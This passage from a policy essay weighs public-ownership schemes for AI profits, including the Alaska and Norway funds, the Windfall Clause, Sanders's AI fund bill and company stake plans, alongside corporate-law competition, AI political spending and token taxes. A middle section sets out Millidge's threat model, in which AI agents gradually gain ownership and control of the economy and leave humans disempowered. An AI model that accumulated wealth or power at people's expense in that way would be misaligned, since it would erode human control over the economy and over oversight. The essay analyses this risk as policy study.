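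Residents have no vote on the fund's investments or on how it votes its shares. They have some say over the money, but less than many thought. In 1999 the state asked voters whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and about 83% said no. A law set the dividend at roughly half the fund's average earnings over five years. Then oil revenue collapsed, and in 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which fell to $1,022. A state senator and two former legislators sued. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the formula did not bind the state, because the legislature has to approve the dividend each year and the governor can veto it.

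Politicians have set the amount in each year's budget ever since. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a US Senate bill that cites Alaska as a precedent, lists dividends of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The accompanying summary puts the assets of Alaska's fund at over $89 billion. The state now takes about 5% of the fund's average value each year, or roughly $4 billion, and the 2025 dividend used only about a sixth of that. The old formula would have paid each resident about $3,800.

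### Norway's shared savings

Norway's oil fund is worth about $2 trillion and owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The finance ministry owns the fund on the public's behalf, and the central bank manages it. The government appoints the central bank's board, which chooses the fund's chief executive. Citizens receive no check from the fund, but it covers roughly a quarter of the government's budget, so they benefit from public services as patients, students or pensioners.

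A 2001 guideline limited Norway's spending from its oil fund to 4% of the fund's value in a normal year. Politicians lowered the limit to 3% in 2017 because they expected smaller returns, and exceeded it in 2020 to pay for the pandemic response. They made both decisions openly and could easily defend them. Norway has protected its savings from the needs of a single budget better than Alaska has, perhaps because Norwegian voters don't receive an annual payment that they can compare with last year's.

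The fund also votes its shares and publishes its votes before company meetings, but it can't control a listed company alone because it may not own more than 10% of the voting shares. It has long refused to own companies that an ethics council links to serious harm. But in November 2025, Norway's parliament suspended these exclusions while it reconsidered the rules, after the government warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Those shares had become so valuable that the public could hardly afford to give them up. A country that relied on dividends from AI companies would face the same problem whenever it considered restricting them.

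### A promise to share a windfall

AI companies could also promise part of their future profits to the public. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that they sign a binding commitment to donate a share of any extremely large profits. The amount would depend on profit as a share of world output, with higher rates on higher slices of profit, as with income tax.

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

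| Slice of the year's profit | Share of world output | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $268 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $24.12 billion |
| $2.68 trillion to $5 trillion | Above 1% | 20% | $464 billion |
| Total | | | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10% of its profit, or about $49 per person if ten billion people shared the money equally. The rate rises to 50% on profits above a tenth of world output.

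A promise to share windfall profits costs little for a company that will probably never earn them. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1% chance of such profits and put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million, though the 10% discount rate they state gives something closer to $1 billion. They compare the promise to stock options, which can look modest when a company grants them. Options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005 eventually earned him more than $5.3 billion before tax. Courts would judge the directors by what the promise was worth when they made it, so the best time to sign was years ago. A company that investors already value at hundreds of billions of dollars is more likely to earn a windfall, which makes the promise more expensive.

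World output is now about $120 trillion, so a company that signed today would owe nothing until its yearly profit passed $120 billion. It could also stay below that figure by spending its revenue on data centers. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about this and concede that taxation might be better overall. But a tax needs a political majority and its revenue usually stays within one country, while a company can sign voluntarily and send the money anywhere. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open who would distribute the money. Unless the contract let someone enforce it for the recipients, they would depend on the company's goodwill.

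### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, introduced in June 2026, would require every company with more than $200 million a year in sales from AI, data centers, AI chips or advanced robotics to pay a tax in new shares. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion to a public fund, which would then own half the company. The company would owe the fund more shares whenever it issued stock later. Companies with other businesses would have to split off the AI part first.

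The bill would give the public control as well as income. Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and place representatives on company boards. Those representatives would promote the welfare of workers, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial soundness, even when this cost other shareholders money. State law normally forbids directors to do that, which the bill would override. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter. With half the votes, the commission could block any proposal, and it would win most contests because some shareholders never vote.

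The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by the Senate majority leader and the House speaker. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own AI stock. But a party that held the presidency and both chambers would write all the lists and could fill the remaining seats with sympathetic independents. Commissioners could lose their jobs only for misconduct or neglect, although the Supreme Court has struck down similar protection at some other agencies. A person worried about how AI companies treat her could influence the commission only through national elections.

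The dividend from Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed AI fund is less certain than he suggests, because Congress would have to vote for the payments each year, as Alaska's legislature does. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5% yearly dividend could pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but the bill only authorizes Congress to spend that amount.

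The fund would also need cash for the payouts. Under the bill, payouts must not require it to sell shares, so it would depend largely on company dividends. Private shareholders would own the other half and receive the same amount per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion in total. Big American technology companies that pay dividends typically pay less than 1% of their share price. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion, or about $200 a person.

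Existing shareholders would bear the cost. If $5,000 of the woman's $50,000 in index funds were in AI businesses, the tax would take about $2,500 of it. Payments of $1,000 a year would make up for that in the third year, but payments of $200 a year would take more than twelve years. Someone with no savings would gain from the first payment, which is the main argument for creating a public fund rather than advising people to buy shares. A fund would also help because savers can't always buy shares. Trammell points out in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that the sultan of Oman could invest in xAI while it was private, but an ordinary American retirement account could not. Anthropic has since listed, so small investors can now buy shares in one leading developer, but early backers had already made most of their gains.

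In a survey reported in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms* (Stanciuc, 2026), 69% of respondents supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to a public fund. People may feel differently once they learn how this would affect their pensions. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes Sanders's bill as unlikely to pass while Republicans control Congress. The bill will lapse in January 2027 if Congress doesn't act.

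American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* also objects to the bill's design, because public representatives with the same goals would sit on the boards of competing companies, which could lead the companies to coordinate. The bill forbids coordination, but this seems hard to prove when every representative has the same instructions. Supporters might answer that some coordination would be welcome, since companies often say they can't slow down unless their rivals do. On that view, the ban removes one of the bill's best uses.

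### Stakes that AI companies offer

AI companies have themselves proposed public ownership. In 2025 Anthropic suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI. In 2026 OpenAI proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, and The Decoder reports that it would invest in both AI companies and the wider economy. Spreading the investments this way would protect citizens if AI shares fell, but it would give them little control over any one developer. In Britain, *A Piece of the Machine* (Byrne, 2026) called for a national fund that would help build AI infrastructure and pay a dividend.

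The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI was in early talks about a public stake. If OpenAI were worth $800 billion, a 5% stake would be worth $40 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $6 a year.

The public might give up a good deal for such a small payment. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, raises the conflict of interest in a government owning part of a company it regulates. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The government's conflict of interest would grow with its stake. If a safety rule cut the value of AI shares by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion, and a government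 that had promised everyone a dividend would have to explain why the dividend was shrinking. Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, reply that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. People who own part of a company may well follow what it does more closely, but Alaskans have probably been more interested in the size of their check.

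On October 18, 2026, shortly before its listing, Anthropic announced its own Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5% of the company's shares. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026), the board could add another 2% each time the company's value rose 50% above a base. If the base were $1 trillion, the fund would start with $50 billion and could have $105 billion once the company reached $1.5 trillion. Anthropic says the fund and earlier pledges, including its founders', would together commit about a fifth of its shares to public benefit.

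Stock is a firmer commitment than a promise of future profits, because the company can't reduce what it owes by spending more. But the plan still needed shareholders' approval when Anthropic announced it, and the company had not disclosed who would run the fund or whom it would support. The board may decline to add the extra shares. Even if the fund's shares carry ordinary votes, the founders can outvote them. So far the public might receive gifts, which are worth something if the money is well spent, but nobody outside the company can demand any of it.

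### When workers or customers own the company

In a worker cooperative, the people who work for a company own it and usually have one vote each. In an employee ownership trust, trustees hold a controlling stake on behalf of all the employees, who may receive a share of the profits but usually own no shares themselves. British tax law has encouraged these trusts since 2014, and the retailer John Lewis has had a similar structure since 1929. John Lewis staff received no bonus in 2023, 2024 or 2025, which shows that owning a company doesn't guarantee an income from it.

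Both forms tie ownership to a job. Suppose the shrinking German insurer belonged to such a trust and shared €30 million of profit among its 3,000 employees, or €10,000 each. Ten years later, it shares €80 million among 400 employees, or €200,000 each. The 2,600 who left get nothing. Those who remain have a strong reason not to replace anyone who retires, since each new colleague would take a share.

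The economist Benjamin Ward predicted in 1958 that worker-run companies would restrict their numbers in this way. Real cooperatives have often behaved better. Ben Craig and John Pencavel studied plywood mills in the American Northwest and found that when prices fell, cooperatives mostly cut pay while ordinary mills cut jobs. However, the members were protecting existing colleagues, and they could let AI agents take over the work of people who retire without dismissing anybody. A trust could keep former employees as beneficiaries for life, but it would still exclude everyone who never got a job there.

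Customer ownership doesn't depend on labor, so if the insurer were a mutual, the woman would remain a part-owner even if it employed nobody. The greater threat to mutuals has been their own customers voting to convert them into ordinary companies. In 1997 the Halifax, then Britain's largest building society (a mutual savings and mortgage lender), converted after such a vote, and more than seven million of its members received shares. None of the British building societies that converted in those years is still independent. Nationwide, which stayed mutual, began requiring new members to assign any windfall from a conversion to charity, so that they would gain nothing by voting for one. An AI-run mutual would need a similar rule from the start, because its members could otherwise sell their control for a one-time payment.

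### Millidge's case against relying on ownership

Owning capital may not protect humanity after AI takes over most work, though people sometimes assume that humanity could live on its investments. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humanity's position to that of Europe's landowning aristocrats before the Industrial Revolution, who owned most of the capital and controlled the government but still lost their dominance within a century or two.

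Millidge gives several reasons. Wealth moved from farmland to factories and railways, which aristocrats were slow to buy. They couldn't buy a share of everything, because much of the growth came from new businesses that needed little outside money. Today's index funds likewise leave out most start-ups. Owners also can't charge borrowers the full value of their capital to the borrowers, who know more about a new business. If AI agents can hold property, they will keep some of the difference and invest it. Shareholders already have little control over managers, who know far more about the company, and AI managers would be faster and harder to follow.

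Small losses of ownership add up over time. The table assumes that people start out owning everything and that the economy doubles ten times, with AI systems taking a fixed part of people's share during each doubling.

| Part of people's share lost per doubling | Their share at the end | Their wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 926 times |
| 10% | 35% | 357 times |
| 50% | 0.1% | The same |

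The middle row fits Millidge's view well. People lose most of their power over the economy but become far richer, and he expects living standards to rise during a transition that lasts decades or longer. The last row is probably too pessimistic. If AI systems took half of the new wealth but none of the old, people would end up with about 6% of the economy and 58 times what they started with. A shrinking share could still hurt them, because land and energy are limited and an AI company with a thousand times as much money could outbid someone with 58 times as much.

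The comparison with aristocrats also has weaknesses. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* replies that aristocrats were individuals, some of whom became industrialists and profited greatly. The humans who overtook the aristocrats could also own property, which AI systems can't do at present, so the leak of wealth that Millidge describes depends partly on whether the law lets them own it. Millidge recommends that people prevent AI systems from becoming independent economic actors, and thinks there is little commercial reason to build such systems. If that holds, wealth would leak to founders and early investors, and a public fund could address that inequality.

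The essay *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about capital. It argues that if AGI (AI that can do almost any intellectual work) makes labor worth little, people who already own things will keep their position and nobody else will be able to work their way up. The best version of this future, in a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway".

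Public ownership would improve either future, because it can give people an enforceable claim to income without requiring them to work. Alaska's dividend pays a baby in Anchorage the same amount as an oil engineer. Unlike a strike or a worker director's seat, a law that pays every resident equally can work just as well when none of them has a job. Millidge's argument is a good reason to doubt that ownership would keep people in charge, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could provide for them.

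### What protects the claim?

The public's claim still depends on the state to enforce it. Britain's landowners kept their legal titles throughout the Industrial Revolution. Much of their later decline came from cheap imported grain and from a parliament that answered to a wider electorate and taxed large inheritances, at rates of up to 40% by 1919. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes could cut their dividends as lawfully as Parliament taxed the landowners' estates.

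A public fund could even make this more likely. If AI companies' dividends went to the treasury, the government would need its people as little as an oil state does. Some economists have therefore urged oil states to pay oil revenue to citizens and then tax part of it back, so that governments have to ask for it. AI companies could similarly pay dividends directly into citizens' accounts. The state could still change the law to take that money, but it would have to do so openly instead of leaving a payment out of the budget.

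Giving people shares would be firmer still, provided they couldn't sell them. In 1992 Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs for very little, and a few buyers ended up with much of the country's industry.

Citizens' shares would also be safer if they were the same shares that pension funds and foreign governments held, because a company couldn't cheat one group without cheating the others. But citizens' own government could still keep the dividends the fund collected instead of paying them out. People in countries without large AI companies would have no claim under Sanders's bill. Trammell argues that full automation would also end the main way such countries catch up, which is to combine imported capital with their own cheap labor. A worldwide, steeply progressive tax on capital would benefit people in these countries, and he thinks little else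 would keep inequality from becoming extreme. However, no existing body could collect such a tax.

People with an income claim have one unusual protection, because they can tell whether a payment arrived without understanding an AI system or trusting a report that one wrote. Alaskans noticed immediately when their payments were cut in half in 2016, and they had a published formula to compare them with. Two years later they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to pay the full amount. The legislature would not agree, and in 2025, with Dunleavy still in office, Alaskans received $1,000.

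## Would these reforms survive competition and lobbying?

Alaska's politicians cut the dividend in public, so voters could at least blame them. Companies can often escape a rule with less public attention, by moving to where it doesn't apply or by paying for campaigns against it.

Whether a reform survives competition and lobbying depends largely on whether it applies to companies based on where they are registered or where their customers are. Suppose a law required a flood insurer to have a person check every claim that its AI agents reject, which added $15 to a yearly premium of $1,000. If a rival could sell to the same customers without that duty, price-comparison sites would list the rival first, and many people would choose it because they don't expect a flood. The insurer would have to lobby against the law, move, or lose business. If the law covered everyone who sold flood insurance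 in the state, no insurer could gain by registering elsewhere.

### How a company chooses its law

An American company can incorporate, or register as a legal entity, in any state, even one where it has no office. Courts across the country then apply that state's law to disputes among its shareholders, directors and officers. A company can switch states without relocating its operations, usually by having its board propose the change and holders of a majority of the shares approve it. Delaware gets more than a quarter of its revenue from company taxes and fees, so it has a strong reason to keep directors happy.

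A company that chooses where to incorporate also chooses the law on public benefit status, directors' duty of oversight, and shareholders' right to sue. It mostly can't choose its insurance rules, employment law or sales taxes this way, because these apply where the customer or worker is. Some German companies make a similar choice when they convert to the European Company legal form to limit worker representation on their boards.

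The recent contest among states for incorporations began in January 2024, when a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla. The state's Supreme Court restored it almost two years later, but by then Tesla had reincorporated in Texas. Bloomberg Law's *Nevada Reincorporation Trend Tied to Amended Code* (2025) describes how Texas and Nevada amended their laws to attract companies and how Delaware quickly amended its own in response.

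Delaware's change, which became law in March 2025, 36 days after it was introduced, mostly concerns deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. A founder might sell the company another business that he owns. He used to need approval from both a committee of independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders to avoid a full court review of whether the deal was fair. Under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* (2025), either one is enough unless he is buying out the other shareholders. The act also generally doesn't treat a shareholder with less than a third of the votes as controlling the company. Musk had about 22% of Tesla when the judge treated him as in control of his pay deal. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the act in February 2026 (Larkin, Micheletti and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality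 of SB21 Provisions*, 2026).

Texas went further with S.B. 29, which its sponsor says should make the state "the corporate law capital of America" (Texas Senate Research Center, *Bill Analysis, S.B. 29*, 2025). A companion law, S.B. 1057, deals with shareholder proposals (Texas Senate Research Center, *Bill Analysis, S.B. 1057*, 2025). The table compares what shareholders of a listed company need in the two states.

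| What a shareholder wants to do | Delaware | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Sue directors on the company's behalf | Any number of shares, for an ordinary company | Up to 3% of the shares, if the company sets a minimum |
| Hold a director liable | Proof of a breach of duty, though many charters rule out damages for carelessness | Proof of a breach involving fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers |
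| Put a proposal to a vote | $2,000 to $25,000 of shares under the federal rule, depending on how long she has held them | $1 million or 3% of the shares, if the company adopts this rule |

A Texas company can adopt the limit on shareholder proposals only if it has its main office in the state or is listed on a Texas stock exchange. Shareholders may pool their holdings to reach $1 million, but they must then ask holders of at least 67% of the votes for support. Shareholders who wanted a report on the insurer's claims agents would have to pay for that campaign themselves.

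Southwest Airlines used the limit on lawsuits almost at once. Vladimir Gusinsky, who owned 100 of its roughly 491 million shares, complained to the board after the airline stopped carrying bags for free. Before he sued, the directors changed the bylaws to require a 3% stake, or about 14.7 million shares, to sue on the company's behalf. Jones Day's *Federal Court Upholds Texas's Stock Ownership Threshold for Shareholder Derivative Claims* (2026) explains that they didn't need a shareholder vote. A federal judge dismissed his case in March 2026. Gibson Dunn's *Federal Court Enforces Texas SB 29 To Bar Derivative Suits* (2026) presents this as protection against frivolous suits, which the firm had also argued to the court on behalf of business groups. Gusinsky's suit is a decent example of the suits those groups had in mind, since he had very little at stake and was suing over baggage fees.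 But the same bylaw would have stopped a pension fund that owned 2.9% of the company and had evidence of fraud.

SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's AI company xAI in early 2026, combined several of these limits before it listed in June. In Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions* (2026), the law professor Mohsen Manesh explains that SpaceX's bylaws forbid shareholders to sue as a group and send many securities fraud claims to private arbitration. The bylaws also require a 3% stake to sue on the company's behalf, which is about $53 billion of stock at the listing's $1.77 trillion valuation. Even Norway's oil fund, with its typical stake of about 1.5%, would need to join with another shareholder of the same size to bring such a suit.

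Before SpaceX listed its shares, an investor group called SOC warned that the company was removing "seemingly all of the accountability mechanisms" of the past half-century, according to The National Law Review. Courts have yet to decide whether SpaceX's restrictions on securities suits are allowed.

### Who has moved

Few companies have left Delaware so far. Jetley and Mulford's *DExit Trends* counts 33 companies worth at least $250 million that left between January 2024 and July 1, 2026, and five that moved in. About two-thirds of American companies are incorporated in Delaware, according to the Daily Journal's *The Race for Corporate America*, so the 33 are probably between 1% and 2% of the large listed companies there. Of companies that listed in the first half of 2026, 87% chose Delaware, up from 77% in 2025. But Delaware's share by value was only 7%, because SpaceX, which is incorporated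 elsewhere, was much bigger than the rest.

The shareholders who approve a move are often the people it protects. At six of the twelve companies that left in the first half of 2026, a single shareholder had more than a third of the votes. Michael Dell, for instance, had 78% at Dell Technologies. At the other six, support ranged from 50% to 63%, which means many ordinary investors did not support the move.

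Shareholders can defeat a company's plan to reincorporate in another state when nobody dominates the vote. Only 31% supported the aircraft maker Archer Aviation's proposed move to Texas. Its shareholders had earlier failed to approve a clause shielding officers from damages, a protection that Texas and Nevada provide automatically, as LexBlog's *July Reincorporation Update* (2026) points out.

A move can also interrupt lawsuits. Shareholders sued Tesla's directors in Delaware three times in the weeks before the vote to leave the state, the last time only hours before. A Delaware judge dismissed all three suits in 2026 because Tesla's new bylaws required such cases to go to Texas courts, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Chancery Rejects Race to the Courthouse* (2026).

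Competition has affected more than the few companies that left Delaware, because Delaware changed its law for every company that stayed. If legislators wanted to give the public more power over Delaware companies, perhaps by letting customers enforce a public benefit, they would have to consider how many boards would then propose leaving.

### Can competition discipline companies by itself?

Some scholars welcome this contest. The law professor Ralph Winter argued in 1977 that a state gains little by letting directors cheat shareholders, because investors will pay less for shares in companies there and those companies will struggle to raise money. Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026) argues similarly that SpaceX disclosed its terms and investors could decide whether to accept them. Investors put in about $85 billion, which is some evidence that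 they didn't mind the terms, though index funds buy large companies more or less automatically, regardless of their bylaws.

Even if Winter is right, a lower share price compensates only investors. If weak oversight lets the insurer's agents cheat customers, shareholders may profit, while the woman with the flooded kitchen gets no discount to make up for it. Competition for customers might help her more, but she would need to know before the flood how each insurer treats claims.

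Heavy mandates could also drive AI work away. The insurer's agents can run in any country with a data center, and a developer can open its next laboratory where the rules are lighter. Customers can lose services even when a company doesn't move. Apple and Meta withheld some AI products from the European Union in 2024, citing its regulations. These risks are a good reason for a small country to be careful about what it demands, but a weaker argument against rules for large markets or for services tied to a place. Ohio can still decide who may insure the kitchen there, even if the insurer moves its agents to Ireland.

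### When profits pay for politics

A company that can't avoid a rule by moving may try to have it repealed. The gradual disempowerment argument describes this kind of spillover between institutions. Companies can influence the state that is expected to restrain them. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades paying to shape health policy and public attitudes to smoking. If AI raises profits while wages shrink, companies will have more money to spend on politics and workers will have less. If companies use that money to weaken the rules, they can replace more people with AI, which raises profits again.

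The AI industry became a visible source of money in American elections during the 2026 campaign. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in pledges. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The network opposes strict state laws on AI, and its backers include an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. A rival network, Public First, supports AI safeguards and received $20 million from Anthropic.

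The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes The Intercept's analysis of election records. They spent $21.3 million of this supporting or opposing one congressional candidate, Alex Bores, who lost. He had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog group says this broke disclosure rules.

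The money achieved less in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI groups changing tactics amid a backlash from both parties, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general election races. Most of the Republicans these groups backed lost, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

These results are evidence that AI companies can't yet buy the laws they want. But donors can influence legislators without winning every race. In 2024 the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown, a critic of the industry who then lost his seat, and the next year many Democrats voted for a law the industry wanted. State legislators considering an AI bill have probably heard of Alex Bores, and his race may make some of them more cautious.

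The sums are also small for the companies involved. The $50.7 million spent in the primaries equals about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If AI companies grow as they expect, they could spend a hundred times as much without their shareholders noticing. So far the companies have partly opposed each other, which protects the public only while they disagree.

### Strine's case for outside rules

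Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware who spent much of his career enforcing directors' duties, doesn't think those duties are enough. *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (Strine, 2025) puts regulation from outside the company first. Strine compares business to a soccer match with a poor referee, in which even the cleanest players are committing fouls by the second half. Companies that sell harmful products such as tobacco, asbestos and opioids never pay for all the damage. Their shareholders often keep the profits, so they have little reason to demand restraint.

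He would start by making companies pay for harm their AI systems cause, even if the victim can't prove carelessness. A company couldn't defend itself by saying it didn't understand its system. If a subsidiary in a tax haven ran the system, courts would trace its ownership upward until they found a company with human managers and enough money to pay. That would close much of the gap created when companies choose which law governs them, because the injured person's claim wouldn't depend on where the company had registered.

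Strine still wants each board to have a committee that understands how the company makes money from AI, and another that listens to its workforce. But he expects outside rules to fail if companies can pay to weaken them. He would therefore require American companies to get approval from a supermajority of shareholders for any political spending plan, and ban them from giving to party committees. Britain has required shareholder approval for political donations since the early 2000s, so the idea is practical.

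It would restrain only some of the money, though. Leading the Future's backers include wealthy individuals who gave their own money, which a rule about company funds wouldn't cover. A founder with 78% of the votes could also meet a supermajority requirement alone, unless the law counted only the other shareholders' votes. And index fund managers, whose incentives Strine himself distrusts, would cast many of those remaining votes.

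### Should citizens legislate while they still have leverage?

If companies gain influence as AI spreads, people who want to restrain them should act early. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) makes this argument for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read or write and that AI companies use for billing. A 10% token tax would add 10 cents to each dollar of a customer's bill. The customer's country would collect it, so a company couldn't avoid Greek tax on its Greek users by running its model in a low-tax country.

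To stop companies from underreporting tokens, cloud providers would check the reports against their own records. If that failed, the authorities would charge a standard rate for the type of model or, as a last resort, inspect the model's workings. Irwin and colleagues concede that nobody can yet reliably do the outside checks or set the standard rates, and that companies running models on their own machines could escape.

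The tax would also not apply to AI agents that the insurer bought to replace its claims handlers, because it would cover only final consumers, to avoid discouraging investment.

The argument about timing doesn't depend on this design. Irwin and colleagues want citizens to secure the tax before governments come to depend on AI revenue as oil states depend on oil. But oil states tax oil eagerly, and a government losing revenue from taxes on wages would have every reason to tax AI. The danger is in how it would use the money. Securing a legal claim to a share of the revenue is therefore more urgent for citizens than securing the tax itself.

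Acting early also works only if the law lasts. To protect innovation, Irwin and colleagues suggest phasing in the tax once AI profits become enormous. If a legislature passed it in 2027 and it took effect in 2035, AI companies would have eight years to campaign for repeal, with growing profits to fund the effort. Foreign governments can apply pressure too. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Irwin and colleagues propose that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its AI Act. Joint action is harder to resist, but the EU has since postponed part of the Act and exempted most companies from its sustainability reporting rules.

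### Making a rule hard to repeal

Legislators who expect this pressure can try to bind their successors, which lawyers call entrenchment.

| Method | Example | What it can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supermajority | Delaware needs two-thirds of each house to change its company law | A minority can block repairs |
| Constitutional clause | Alaska can't spend its fund's principal | A bad formula can last for generations |
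| Treaty | The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves | Later voters can't change course |
| Condition for selling in a market | EU data protection law covers foreign companies that serve Europeans | Some companies may stay away |

A supermajority requirement protects a rule only when politicians disagree about changing it. Delaware's 2025 act needed a two-thirds vote in both houses and still became law in 36 days, because legislators from both parties feared that companies would leave the state. Constitutional clauses can be more durable. Alaska's constitution still protects the principal of its Permanent Fund, while the fund's dividend formula, which was set by ordinary law, did not last.

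Rules that are hard to repeal also preserve mistakes. California's voters capped property taxes in their constitution in 1978, largely by limiting how fast a home's taxable value can rise until someone sells it. Neighbors in identical houses can now pay very different amounts, and the rule for homeowners remains despite nearly fifty years of complaints. A constitutional tax on tokens could age far worse, since companies may not bill by the token in ten years. Companies can also use treaties against governments. The Energy Charter Treaty was meant to encourage investment, and fossil fuel companies have used it to claim compensation when governments changed their energy policies.

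*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that constitutions should protect the budgets of bodies that prevent slow-moving harm, so that only a supermajority could change them. But it also warns that AI systems used in government might keep applying the values of 2026 long after people have changed their minds.

Conditions on selling in a market are easier to correct, because a legislature can amend them by ordinary vote. They hold up better against the actions of companies than against those of politicians. To escape such a rule everywhere, a company would have to persuade the legislature in each large market to drop it, although a repeal in one market can encourage repeals in others.

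Legislators can reduce the drawbacks of entrenchment by protecting a right in the constitution and leaving the details to ordinary law. A constitution could say that anyone who loses money or a service through an automated decision can have a person review it, without defining an AI agent or setting a deadline. It could also guarantee residents an equal share of whatever the state earns from AI, and let each parliament choose the tax.

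They can also make repeal slow instead of nearly impossible. Sweden's parliament must pass a constitutional amendment twice, with an election in between. If the right to a human review had that protection, a parliament that wanted to abolish it would have to vote to do so before facing the voters. Insurers could spend heavily on that election, but they couldn't get the change through in 36 days.
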